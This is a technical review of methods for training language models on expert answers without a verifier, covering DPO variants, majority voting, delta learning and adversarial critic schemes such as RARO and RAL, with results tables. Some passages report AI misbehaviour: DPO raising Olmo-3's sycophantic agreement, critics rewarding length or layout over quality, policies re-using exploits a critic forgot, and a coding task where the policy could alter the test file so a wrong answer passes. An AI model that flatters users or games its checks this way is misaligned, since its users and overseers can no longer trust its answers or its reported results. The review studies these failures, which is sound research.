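Labelling by source also produces wrong labels even when the model is much weaker than the expert. Asked to make 24 from 1, 2, 3 and 4 in Countdown, the expert might write (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 and the model 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. Both are correct, but the model's answer is labelled as worse. This happens more often as the model solves more puzzles. Several methods avoid the problem by basing the label on the answer itself.

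Pang and colleagues used known correct answers to build preference pairs. Their model wrote 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and a program compared each final answer with the answer key. Each pair contained a preferred solution with the right answer and a rejected solution with a wrong one. Each iteration used 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Over four iterations, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first iteration gave only 74.8%, so most of the second iteration's gain came from sampling with the improved model. SFT on the dataset's own written solutions reached 63.5%.

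This is strong evidence that preference pairs can improve reasoning, but not that they can do so without a verifier. The answer matcher that labels the pairs is itself a verifier, so DPO here is an alternative only to RLVR's optimiser. A developer with expert essays could not label pairs this way.

Training on such pairs can also affect how well a model detects its own mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of correct and incorrect traces and then asked it to check its own answers. Accuracy on 350 GSM8K problems rose from 83.1% to 86.6%, which is not far outside sampling error. The share of its own mistakes that the model flagged fell from 67.8% to 44.7%, or from roughly 40 of 59 mistakes to 21 of 47. The remaining mistakes may have been harder to spot, but developers who rely on a model to check itself should test whether training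 makes it flag fewer of its mistakes.

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, replaced the answer key with a majority vote, reasoning that mistakes tend to scatter, so several attempts are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer. For each problem, the model writes eight solutions. The preferred solution is one that reaches the most common final answer, and the rejected solution is one that reaches the least common. The method drops problems on which too few solutions agree, with the threshold at half in the first iteration. It weights the remaining pairs by the margin of the vote. If six solutions reach the preferred answer and one reaches the rejected answer, the weight is (6 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.625.

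After two iterations, the base version of Llama 3 8B improved from 41.17% to 63.91% on GSM8K. Using the answer key to label the pairs was only slightly better, at 64.29%. SFT on the majority solutions, without the losing ones, gave 56.71%. On MATH, where the model is right less often, the gain was only 5.26 points.

Majority voting can build training pairs without demonstrations or an answer key, but Prasad and colleagues did use correct answers on a held-out set to choose checkpoints and the voting threshold. Voting also requires answers that a program can recognise as equal, so it would not work for poems, because eight different poems would get one vote each. If a model usually makes the same mistake on some kind of problem, training on the majority answer reinforces that mistake.

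A third way to get a reliable label is to corrupt a good answer. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, split GSM8K's written solutions into steps and replaced the digits in each step with random ones, treating the original step as preferred and the corrupted one as rejected. Falcon2-11B scored 54.66% before training, 55.43% after SFT and 58.91% after DPO on these pairs. Li and colleagues' student models collapsed after imitating traces full of random digits, but here the random digits appear only in the rejected steps. A developer could make similar pairs from a financial analyst's report by altering a figure or removing a premise. The model would learn to avoid the errors the developer thought to introduce, which may not be the ones it usually makes.

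### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the difference between the two answers in a pair matters more than the quality of either, whereas these other methods all try to make the winning answer good. If so, a model can learn from pairs of weak answers, as long as one is reliably better. Learning that difference may improve the model's own answers, even though they are already better than both. SFT on the weak winners would instead make the model's answers worse by making them more like the winners.

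*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes applying this idea to a reasoning model. The developers had already run SFT on long reasoning traces. More SFT on traces from Qwen3-32B, a strong open reasoning model, made their model worse, which they took as a sign that it had little left to learn from imitation. They then built preference pairs, using the same kind of trace as the preferred response and a trace from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs improved the model across a wide range of benchmarks, which suggests that data that no longer helps as demonstrations can still help in comparisons.

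The labels in these pairs depend only on the source of each response, as in SPIN, but both responses contain reasoning and the gap in quality is large. No verifier has to compare individual traces. The pairs still depend indirectly on verification because it was used to train Qwen3, as is also true of traces from R1.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model that was trained on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs and at first scored below its SFT checkpoint. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. This drop in score did not appear in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks, DPO improved helpfulness and preserved reasoning, a smaller benefit than the one reported for Olmo 3.

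Another problem is that if one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the model being trained can lower its loss just by recognising their habits. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B underperformed. Drawing answers from a more varied set of models made it harder to learn the preference from irrelevant features alone.

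Unwanted habits can transfer as well. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that Olmo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreement with users for its own sake) more than doubled during the DPO stage of post-training, and the later RLVR stage did not undo the change. Training only on pairs from the stronger and weaker Qwen models produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

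Delta learning suggests pairing each human demonstration with a worse answer that differs from it only in quality. An analyst's final report might pair better with the analyst's own early draft than with a model's attempt, because the same person wrote the draft and the report. This is extrapolated from work on model-written pairs and would need testing.

### Three rounds of DPO on expert answers

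Cai and colleagues' experiments are the most direct test of the simple conversion on reasoning tasks. For their DPO baseline, they started from the SFT checkpoint, sampled one response per question and trained the model to prefer the expert's answer, with β set to 0.1. They did this for three rounds. They report the best round in their main comparison, but the results of the separate rounds are more informative.

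| Task and model size | Untrained | SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 33.2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| DeepMath accuracy, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 36.5% | 32.8% |
| Poetry score, 1.5B | 35.0 | 53.7 | 48.6 | 10.3 | 29.3 |
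| Poetry score, 3B | 46.5 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 57.1 | 69.8 |
| Poetry score, 7B | 54.0 | 65.4 | 61.6 | 66.5 | 54.1 |

DPO never beat SFT on either mathematical task. On DeepMath, the 3B and 7B models ended well below their untrained versions, by margins several times the sampling error of about two points. Results on poetry were erratic. The 3B model gained 12 points over SFT by the third round, while the 1.5B model fell far below its untrained score in the second. The best round for poetry was the first for the 1.5B model, the second for the 7B model and the third for the 3B model, so a developer could not have known in advance when to stop and would have needed a judge to identify the best round.

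Wrong labels could explain part of the decline on Countdown. The SFT model solved about 40% of the test puzzles, so a similar share of its sampled answers was probably correct. Training made these correct answers less likely whenever they differed from the expert's. This explanation works less well for DeepMath, where a correct bare answer would usually be identical to the expert's. Such a pair would have no effect, because its upward and downward pushes would cancel.

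Likelihood displacement could affect both tasks. Cai and colleagues modelled their baseline on Pang and colleagues' method, but the settings they list include no weight for the added SFT term. Their short winning and losing answers can also be very similar. Plotting the log-probability of held-out expert answers across the three rounds would test for displacement. This check needs no verifier and is worth doing in any DPO run. If the log-probability falls while the loss improves, the model is moving away from the demonstrations.

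### Do bare answers teach a model to skip reasoning?

Another plausible explanation is that DPO teaches the model not to reason because the winning answers contain no reasoning. Suppose the model writes a 500-token trace before its answer and the expert's answer has no trace. If training lowers the log-probability of each trace token by just 0.014, the trace's total log-probability falls by 7. The loss then drops to 0.40, even if the expert's answer has become no more likely and the model has learned nothing about the problem.

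However, this doesn't explain the fall on Countdown. Even before DPO began, the SFT model gained nothing from extra room to reason. Its sampled answers were presumably about as bare as the expert's, so DPO had no habit of reasoning to remove. SFT on bare answers can account for the missing reasoning, but not for the eight-point fall in the second round.

The explanation is more plausible on DeepMath, where SFT lowered the 7B model's score by about two points and the three rounds of DPO then lowered it by more than nine more. If the SFT model still worked through some problems before answering, DPO could have suppressed that work. The length of the model's responses in each round would help show whether it did.

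The poetry score at 3B rose even though none of the winning poems came with reasoning. This does not necessarily count against the explanation, because the judge scores only the poem. Answers without reasoning can teach a model to write better poems without teaching it to plan them, which would be enough for some uses.

The successful methods all include reasoning in both the winner and the loser, which fits the explanation but does not prove it. In Pang and colleagues' pairs, and largely in Prasad and colleagues', the winners were also correct and the losers incorrect, so the gains could have come from either the reasoning or the correctness labels. Lahlou and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison because their winners are demonstrated steps, but their losers contain deliberate errors rather than the model's own attempts. Reasoning in the winners is not sufficient, since plain DPO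 on Pang and colleagues' pairs scored 61.8%, slightly less than SFT on the written solutions.

A cleaner experiment would use one starting model that already reasons, and two sets of pairs that differ only in whether a rationale precedes the expert's answer. Both runs should include the SFT term, so that displacement doesn't confound the result. Attaching the model's own trace to both answers would stop the loss from favouring short responses. But when the trace leads to the model's wrong answer, the preferred response would pair that trace with the expert's different answer, and the model would learn to disregard its own reasoning. To learn reasoning from bare answers, a method needs to compare the answers alone and let the policy find reasoning that leads to a better one, as RARO does with its critic.

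## Training a model against a critic that compares it with the expert

RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization; Cai et al., ICML 2026) is designed for datasets that contain questions and expert answers but no reasoning. It trains one language model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with the expert's, both unlabeled, and picks one or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks its answer, and the critic earns one when it picks the expert's. The critic never sees the policy's reasoning, so the reasoning earns credit only through the answer it leads to, as in RLVR.

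### From expert answers to a reward

The goal is to make the expert's answer likely after the policy has reasoned, but computing that probability requires a sum over all possible reasoning traces, which has too many terms to compute. RARO avoids the sum by training a reward function r(q, a). The reward function is good if the best policy under it would give the expert's answers a high probability.

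Like DPO's, the derivation starts from the best policy for a given reward and KL penalty:

p*(a | q) = p_ref(a | q) × exp(r(q, a) ÷ β) ÷ Z(q)

The reward depends only on the answer, so the same factor, exp(r ÷ β), applies to every trace that leads to that answer. Rewarding answers can therefore change the reasoning that leads to them.

Taking logarithms gives the quantity to increase for each expert answer:

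log p*(a | q) = log p_ref(a | q) + r(q, a) ÷ β − log Z(q)

DPO gets rid of Z(q) by subtracting one answer's reward from another's. Here there is only the expert's answer, so Z(q) stays. But training needs only the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the reward function's parameters. The gradient of log Z(q) is (1 ÷ β) times the average of ∇r over answers drawn from p*, and sampling can estimate that average even though nobody can compute Z(q) itself. The full gradient is therefore

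(1 ÷ β) × (average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over the policy's answers)

Each update raises the reward for the expert's answers and lowers it for the policy's own answers. Suppose a question has three possible answers, which the reference model gives with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the expert gave the third. If β is 1 and all rewards start at zero, the gradient is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the third answer's reward, and −0.7 and −0.2 for the other two, so the reward for the most common wrong answer falls most. After one step of size 1, the best policy for the new rewards gives the expert's answer with probability 0.32 instead of 0.1. Once the policy's answers have the same distribution as the expert's, the increases and decreases cancel on average and the reward function stops changing.

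The second average should use answers from the best policy for the current reward, which is unknown. RARO instead uses answers from the current policy and trains that policy on the current reward with GRPO. This makes the gradient approximate, and the approximation gets worse if the reward changes faster than the policy adapts.

In the last step, Cai and colleagues set r(q, a) equal to the probability that the critic labels answer a as the expert's. The critic's updates should make the label "expert" more likely for an expert's answer and less likely for a policy's answer. Since the probabilities of "expert" and "policy" add up to one, both updates make the correct label more likely. Reinforcement learning produces these updates if the critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The policy gets a reward of 1 when the critic labels its answer as the expert's and 0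 otherwise. Both rewards require only a sampled label, so the critic can reason before choosing one, and GRPO can train both the critic and the policy.

These rewards do not encourage the critic to give calibrated probabilities. If an answer is 60% likely to be the expert's, the critic gets an average reward of 0.6 by always labelling it "expert", but only 0.52 by using that label 60% of the time. GAIL, the older imitation method, trains its discriminator with a logarithmic loss, which is lowest on average when the discriminator's output equals the true probability.

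### Why RARO uses pairs and ties instead

This derivation covers a critic that judges one answer at a time, but RARO's critic compares the policy's answer with the expert's. As the policy improves, its answers become harder to tell from the expert's, and a critic that sees only one answer ends up guessing. If 16 equally good rollouts receive rewards of 0 or 1 at random, GRPO still gives some positive advantages and others negative, and the update pushes the policy in an arbitrary direction. Cai and colleagues observed this kind of instability in their runs.

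They therefore show the critic both answers and let it declare a tie. The rewards become

critic: 1 for picking the expert's answer, τ_crit for a tie, 0 for picking the policy's

policy: 1 if the critic picks its answer, τ_pol for a tie, 0 if the critic picks the expert's

where the two tie rewards, τ_crit and τ_pol, lie between 0 and 1. "Relativistic" in the method's name refers to this comparison. The case for the change is empirical: on DeepMath, the 1.5B model scored 41.3% with the pairwise critic and 36.9% with one that judged answers singly. No proof shows that the pairwise game still maximises the likelihood of the expert's answers, so the derivation motivates RARO without guaranteeing where its training ends up.

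The DPO pairs penalise a correct answer that differs from the expert's, and the tie option also reduces this problem. If the expert writes (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 and the policy writes 1 × 2 × 3 × 4, a critic that evaluates both expressions gets 24 each time and can declare a tie, which gives the policy partial credit.

The critic's instructions still don't match its reward. In mathematics, its instructions are to determine which answer is correct. In poetry, they are to compare two poems as a professor of creative writing would. But the critic gets its full reward for picking the expert's answer, whether or not that answer is better. The instructions and the reward agree as long as the experts do better work than the policy. If the policy writes the better poem, a critic that picks it gets no reward. Any quirk that marks an answer as the expert's, such as its length or layout, is as useful to the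 critic as real quality.

A critic that sees one answer at a time can work under other conditions. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a separate critic to estimate the probability that an answer is the expert's, and used that probability as the reward. With a large enough critic and long enough training, their method matched RLVR on three tasks with checkable answers. They point out that RARO's accuracy stays below RLVR's. However, they used Qwen3 models for the policy and critic, while Cai and colleagues used the older Qwen2.5 models, and the tasks also differed. The results therefore don't show that single answers would have worked better in RARO.

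### One training step

1. Draw a batch of questions with their expert answers and sample 16 rollouts for each question.
2. Remove the traces and pair each of the policy's answers with the expert's answer to the same question. The expert's answer should not always come first, or the critic could earn full marks from position alone.
3. Prompt the same model to act as the critic. For each pair, it writes its own reasoning and ends with a verdict of "answer 1", "answer 2" or "tie".
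4. Reward each of the policy's rollouts according to the verdict.
5. Assemble pairs for training the critic. Half come from the current batch and half from a replay buffer, a store of all the pairs from earlier steps.
6. Have the critic judge these pairs and reward it for each verdict.
7. Put the policy's rollouts and the critic's rollouts in one batch and update the shared model with GRPO.

The update in the last step maximises

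λ_pol × J_pol + λ_crit × J_crit − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

where J_pol and J_crit are the GRPO objectives for the two roles, and the weights λ_pol and λ_crit control how strongly each role shapes the update.

The replay buffer keeps the policy's old answers in the critic's training. Without it, the critic can lose the ability to detect an exploit it used to catch, and the policy can start using that exploit again. The buffer supplies only the old answers. The critic generates new judgments of them, and the policy always trains on new rollouts.

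Cai and colleagues exclude from the update rollouts that exceed a length limit or have no reward because of a formatting or network error. They also drop two normalisations from standard GRPO, the division by the group's standard deviation and the adjustment for response length, because they found that both introduced bias.

### A worked example

Take τ_pol = 0.6 and τ_crit = 0.55, the values used for Countdown and DeepMath. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at one question. The critic prefers the policy's answer 3 times, declares 9 ties and prefers the expert's answer 4 times. The mean reward is

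(3 × 1 + 9 × 0.6 + 4 × 0) ÷ 16 = 8.4 ÷ 16 = 0.525

With no division by the standard deviation, the advantages are

| Verdict | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's answer preferred | 3 | 1 | +0.475 |
| Tie | 9 | 0.6 | +0.075 |
| Expert's answer preferred | 4 | 0 | −0.525 |

The update strongly reinforces the three winning rollouts, slightly reinforces the nine ties and makes the four losing rollouts less likely. A tie has a larger advantage when the policy is weaker. With 1 win, 3 ties and 12 losses, the mean reward would be 0.175 and a tie would have an advantage of +0.425. Once the policy wins more than 60% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, a tie earns less than the mean reward and the update makes ties less likely.

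The critic compares all 16 rollouts with the same expert answer. If that answer is unusually good, every rollout gets a lower reward, but subtracting the group's mean reward removes most of the effect. The policy therefore learns mainly from the differences between its own attempts.

Suppose the critic assigns a probability p of at least 0.5 to one answer being the expert's. Picking that answer gives an average reward of p, while declaring a tie always gives 0.55, so the critic should declare a tie unless p is above 0.55. A tie gives 0.03 more reward on average when p is 0.52, and 0.25 less when p is 0.80.

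GRPO applies this rule without the critic stating a probability. Ties become more common only on pairs where the critic's other verdicts are right less than 55% of the time. If the critic judges a pair 16 times, picking the expert's answer 8 times and the policy's twice and declaring 6 ties, its mean reward is about 0.71. A tie then has an advantage of about −0.16, so the update makes ties on such pairs less likely. If it instead picks each answer 5 times and declares 6 ties, the mean is about 0.52 and a tie has an advantage of about +0.03, so the update makes ties more likely.

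If the policy's answers are indistinguishable from the expert's, the critic's best choice is to declare a tie every time. All 16 rollouts then earn 0.6, every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing, whereas random verdicts would have kept changing it. The policy also stops learning if the critic declares ties because it is too weak to detect real differences. These two situations are hard to tell apart from the rewards alone.

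### The settings to choose

Four settings are specific to RARO. Cai and colleagues kept the policy's tie reward the same for all three tasks and changed the other three:

| Setting | Countdown | DeepMath | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's tie reward (τ_pol) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Critic's tie reward (τ_crit) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Weight on the policy's objective (λ_pol) | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Weight on the critic's objective (λ_crit) | 1/2 | 8/9 | 2/3 |

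The critic's tie reward sets how confident it must be before it picks an answer. When the reward is above 0.5, some uncertain pairs end in ties. At 0.5, the value used for poetry, the critic's best guess earns at least as much on average as a tie. Poems by experts and by small models probably differ enough that the critic usually has some basis for choosing.

The tie reward is what the policy receives when the critic judges its answer to be as good as the expert's. It matters most when there is only one right answer, because a correct policy can then only tie. If the tie reward is too low, a wrong answer that occasionally fools the critic can receive nearly as much reward as a right one. If it is close to 1, the policy gains little from being preferred to the expert.

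The two weights set how much training emphasizes the critic's objective relative to the policy's. A critic that falls behind the policy gives it unreliable rewards, while a policy with very little weight learns slowly. On DeepMath, the critic's objective has eight times the weight of the policy's. This is likely because judging a DeepMath answer can be as hard as solving the problem, while checking a Countdown answer takes a few lines of arithmetic.

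Results were not very sensitive to these choices. On DeepMath at 1.5B, validation accuracy stayed between 40.7% and 42.0% as the critic's tie reward went from 0.52 to 0.60. Cutting the policy's tie reward from 0.6 to 0.2 reduced accuracy from 42.0% to 40.8%. On poetry, the score was 66.2 with a policy weight of 1/3, 68.8 with 2/3 and 64.0 with 4/5. A developer without a verifier to tune against could reasonably start from the values in the table.

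The remaining settings stayed the same across tasks. Each group had 16 rollouts sampled at a temperature of 1. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶. The KL coefficient β was 0.001, which made the penalty much weaker than in *DeepSeekMath*, where β was 0.04. Clipping removed the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% or lower it by more than 20%.

The choice of prompt for the critic is also important. At the start of training, the critic is an ordinary instruction-tuned model following that prompt, so the first rewards depend entirely on how the model already judges answers. Training then adjusts its judgement towards the demonstrations.

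### Results

Cai and colleagues compared RARO with four other ways to use the same demonstrations, and with RLVR where a verifier existed. The likelihood reward scores a trace by how probable it makes the expert's answer. For DPO and the likelihood reward, the table gives the best result from several rounds or variants. All figures are percentages, and the poetry figures show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

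| Method | Countdown 1.5B | DeepMath 1.5B | DeepMath 3B | DeepMath 7B | Poetry 1.5B | Poetry 3B | Poetry 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| Rationalization | 12.5 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 48.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| DPO | 40.4 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
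| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 7.8 | 17.2 | 25.0 |
| RLVR | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | – | – | – |

RARO did better than every other verifier-free method on every task and at every size. On DeepMath, its lead over the next-best method grew from 3.6 points at 1.5B parameters to 6.0 at 3B and 8.2 at 7B. The 3.6-point lead could be due to chance, since each score has a sampling error of about two points. That error was estimated by resampling the test questions, so it doesn't include variation between training runs.

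On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of RLVR's improvement over the untrained model. On DeepMath, it achieved 55% of that improvement at 1.5B, 59% at 3B and 60% at 7B. In a summary for general readers, Cai and colleagues write that RARO came close to verifier-based training where verifiers were available, which is true of Countdown but not of DeepMath. RLVR is still the better choice for a developer who has a verifier for problems like DeepMath's.

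On Countdown, the RARO policy learned to search for a solution, although no demonstration contained a search and the model trained by SFT on the same answers did not search. In a published trace for the earlier puzzle with the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, the policy tried one combination after another, noted whether each result was too high or too low, and reached 48 ÷ (19 − (11 + 6)) on its twentieth attempt. The search was clumsy, and four of the attempts repeated earlier ones.

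On poetry, GPT-5 preferred the 7B model's poem to the expert's for 64 of the 256 test requests after RARO and 15 after SFT. GPT-5 also scored each poem on its own, out of 100. At 3B, RARO and the best round of DPO had similar scores, 71.9 and 69.8, but RARO's poems beat the expert's more than twice as often as DPO's did.

### What it costs

The policy and critic are the same model, so only one set of weights has to be in memory. A training step still takes longer than with RLVR, because the critic has to write out its reasoning.

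| Task | RLVR, seconds per step | RARO, seconds per step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 270 | 310 | +15% |
| DeepMath | 250 | 330 | +32% |

RARO also needed more steps than RLVR to reach the same accuracy on Countdown with identical settings, because the critic has to learn to tell good answers from bad ones before its verdicts are useful. Since each step also takes longer, a RARO run that needed twice as many steps as RLVR on Countdown would take 2.3 times as long overall.

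The larger increase in compute comes from moving from SFT to any kind of reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues ran SFT, rationalization and DPO on eight H100 GPUs. For RARO, RLVR and the likelihood reward, they used 16 GPUs for the two smaller models and 32 for the 7B model.

### How much of the signal is answer matching

On DeepMath, the expert's answer is the dataset's answer key, and the critic sees it in every pair. If the policy gives the same answer, the best verdict is a tie. If the answers differ, the expert's is almost certainly correct, so the critic only has to work out which answer is the expert's.

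The policy can then receive a noisy version of a verifier's reward. Suppose that, when the answers differ, the critic picks the expert's in 50% of cases, declares a tie in 40% and picks the policy's in 10%. A wrong answer earns 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.34 on average, while a matching answer earns 0.6. More generally, write s for how often the critic picks the expert's answer when the two differ and w for how often it picks the policy's. Right answers earn more by

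0.6 × s − 0.4 × w

which is positive as long as the critic picks the expert's answer more than two-thirds as often as the policy's. Even a mediocre critic meets that condition. However, a critic that could only recognise identical answers would declare a tie on all the others as well, and the policy would learn nothing. Some ability to solve problems is still necessary. In a published example, a 7B critic worked through a double integral itself, got π and picked the answer that agreed.

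A much simpler reward comes close to RARO's result on DeepMath. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a 1.5B model for how closely the text of its answer resembled the reference answer, without using a critic. The model scored 38.5% on DeepMath with ordinary GRPO and 39.7% with the paper's own variant, compared with 41.3% for RARO. Both gaps could be sampling error. On Countdown, the same reward gave 45.1% and 48.4%, clearly below RARO's 54.4%. The RARO results in the paper's table are identical to those Cai and colleagues published, so they are not a replication.

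The critic probably contributes more on Countdown because a puzzle can have several correct answers. Text similarity gives a correct expression little credit if it looks nothing like the expert's, while a critic can calculate the value of both. In one published example, a 1.5B critic compared two attempts to make 24 from 20, 45, 10 and 23. It calculated that the first came to 24 and the second to 87, and chose the first. It did not mention that the second also broke the rules by using a 2, which was not among the given numbers. Apart from such lapses, the critic was checking answers by arithmetic, as a verifier would, which may be why RARO comes so close to RLVR on this task. With only two mathematical tasks to compare, it is hard to say how general this pattern is, but it suggests that RARO works best where the model can already check answers fairly well, even if nobody has written a program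 to do it.

### What poetry adds, and what remains untested

Poetry is the best evidence that a critic can supply a useful reward where no verifier could exist, because a poem has no correct answer to match or calculate. The critic's reasons are also hardest to assess for poetry. In the published example, the critic compares two poems about remembering the dead and credits one with "a more static and inventive feeling", but its reasoning rarely refers to particular lines. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot extract a stable set of criteria from the critic, and that it may prefer very different answers at different points in training.

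The similarity reward complicates this result too. With it, Hernandez and colleagues report a poetry score of 68.0 at 1.5B using their own variant and 54.6 using ordinary GRPO. RARO scored 67.8 at that size. Hernandez and colleagues cite the Qwen3 report for their judge, so the two papers may have used different judges, and the scores may not be comparable. If they are, a critic is not the only way to get most of the gain at this size. Scoring both methods' poems with the same judge would be an easy way to settle this.

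Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments on Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. They chose this family because its models had not yet learned to reason at length, which makes any new reasoning easier to attribute to RARO. The experiments therefore don't show whether RARO would improve a model that already reasons well. Larger models did not always do better. On Countdown, RARO's accuracy fell from 54.4% at 1.5B to 49.7% at 3B, though RLVR's also fell, from 57.7% to 53.5%. Training rarely allowed more than 2,048 tokens of reasoning, while current reasoning models may write tens of thousands on such problems.

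The experiments also did not include financial analysis, which Together AI (2026), the company where the three researchers work, names alongside poetry as work that RARO makes trainable. An analyst's report is much longer than a poem, and it can contain factual errors that a critic without access to the underlying data could not catch.

The poetry results depend on GPT-5, which wrote the requests and judged the poems. It based each request on the expert's poem, so that poem was bound to fit the request well, which may have made the win rates too low. GPT-5 may also like poems by other language models more than human readers would, which would make the win rates too high. A blind comparison of the same 256 pairs by poets would show whether either effect matters.

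## Other ways to build the critic

RARO's critic compares two answers without seeing the reasoning, gives one of three verdicts, and works without a verifier. Other methods differ on each of these points. They also use different models, data and tasks, so comparisons within one paper are more informative than comparisons between papers.

### One answer or two at a time

In RAL (Reinforced Adversarial Learning), Bou and colleagues have the critic judge each answer on its own. A training step works like this:

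1. The policy reasons about each question several times and writes an answer each time. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of 0 and never reaches the critic.
2. The critic, a separate model, reads the question and one answer, without the trace. It outputs a single token, A for "expert" or B for "policy", and does not reason beforehand.
3. The policy's reward is the probability that the critic gives to A. GRPO updates the whole rollout, so the reward affects the reasoning as well as the answer.
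4. The critic trains on the policy's answers and the experts' answers to the same questions. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.

Like GAIL's loss, and unlike RARO's rewards for its critic, this favours accurate probabilities. With equal numbers of expert and policy answers, an ideal critic would output

D = p_expert(answer) ÷ (p_expert(answer) + p_policy(answer))

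The reward therefore depends on how common an answer is among the experts' answers compared with the policy's. Suppose 10% of human stories and 50% of a policy's stories have an ominous tone, and the stories differ in no other way. An ominous story would score 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17, and any other story 0.9 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.64. Even if ominous stories were as good as the rest, they would score lower because the policy writes them more often than humans do. The policy would learn to write fewer of them until they made up 10% of its stories, at which point every story would score 0.5.

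A critic that learns much faster than the policy can soon give every answer a score near zero. To prevent this, RAL skips the critic's update whenever the critic's recent accuracy is above a threshold (90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks). After a set number of skips, it updates the critic anyway.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong et al., 2025) trains the critic on pairs of answers but has it score single answers. Its method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains small chat models on GPT-5-Chat's responses. The critic's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models, with the teacher's response always preferred. The policy's reward is the critic's score for its response. These scores have no absolute meaning, but this doesn't matter for GRPO, which only compares answers to the same question.

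All five student models scored higher on all four test sets with GAD than with SFT on the teacher's responses, usually by one or two points on a scale where the teacher scored about 50. With the pairwise loss, a 3B student scored 48.9 on held-out conversations, compared with 47.9 with an ordinary classification loss and 47.5 with SFT. Giving the critic some training before the policy started to learn from it also helped. Without that warm-up, a 7B student scored 49.0, slightly below SFT, instead of 50.8. The tasks were general conversations, so these results are only weak evidence of how well GAD would work for reasoning.

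Cai and colleagues also got better results from pairs of answers than from single answers. But in both studies the critic was the same size as the policy, while RAL's best results came from much larger critics.

### A verdict or a continuous score

When every attempt at a question is wrong, a verifier scores them all zero and GRPO gets no training signal. A continuous score can still rank the attempts. Suppose RAL's critic gives four wrong answers scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. GRPO then strongly reinforces the last answer, although the critic assigned a 95% probability that the policy wrote it.

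This helps if answers closer to the truth get higher scores. If the differences in score are noise, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. RARO drops that division, but RAL keeps it. On multiplication problems, Bou and colleagues found that answers with smaller numerical errors tended to get higher scores, and that this relationship was stronger for larger critics.

The clearest advantage over a yes-or-no reward came in a chemistry task, in which the policy works out a molecule's formula from its structure, written as a line of text. RAL scored 81.6% and RLVR 67.9%. Bou and colleagues suggest that the critic provided a signal on questions where every attempt was wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying a critic's score by the verifier's result gave 77.6%, and this reward, like RLVR's, is zero for every wrong answer.

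### How large the critic should be

RAL's critic is a separate model, so it can differ in size from the policy. The table shows results for critics the same size as the policy and for the best larger critics.

| Task and policy size | SFT | RLVR | RAL, critic as large as the policy | RAL, larger critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication, 0.6B | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4B) |
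| Countdown-Code, 1.7B | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.88 (32B) |
| Molecular formulas, 8B | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32B) |

Countdown-Code is a programming version of Countdown. The policy writes its expression into a Python file and also returns the test file, which it could alter to make a wrong answer pass. Scores for this task are average rewards, and a well-formed attempt that fails still receives 0.2.

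On the first two tasks, critics the same size as the policy performed clearly worse than RLVR, while larger ones matched it. *TraceForge* (2026), a distillation project whose critic judges reasoning traces, reports that a critic smaller than the policy learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. That critic still scored well on held-out pairs but gave the policy nothing to learn from, so a critic's accuracy alone does not show that it is useful.

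SFT beat every reinforcement learning method on molecular formulas, so it is worth trying first even when a task seems to need reasoning.

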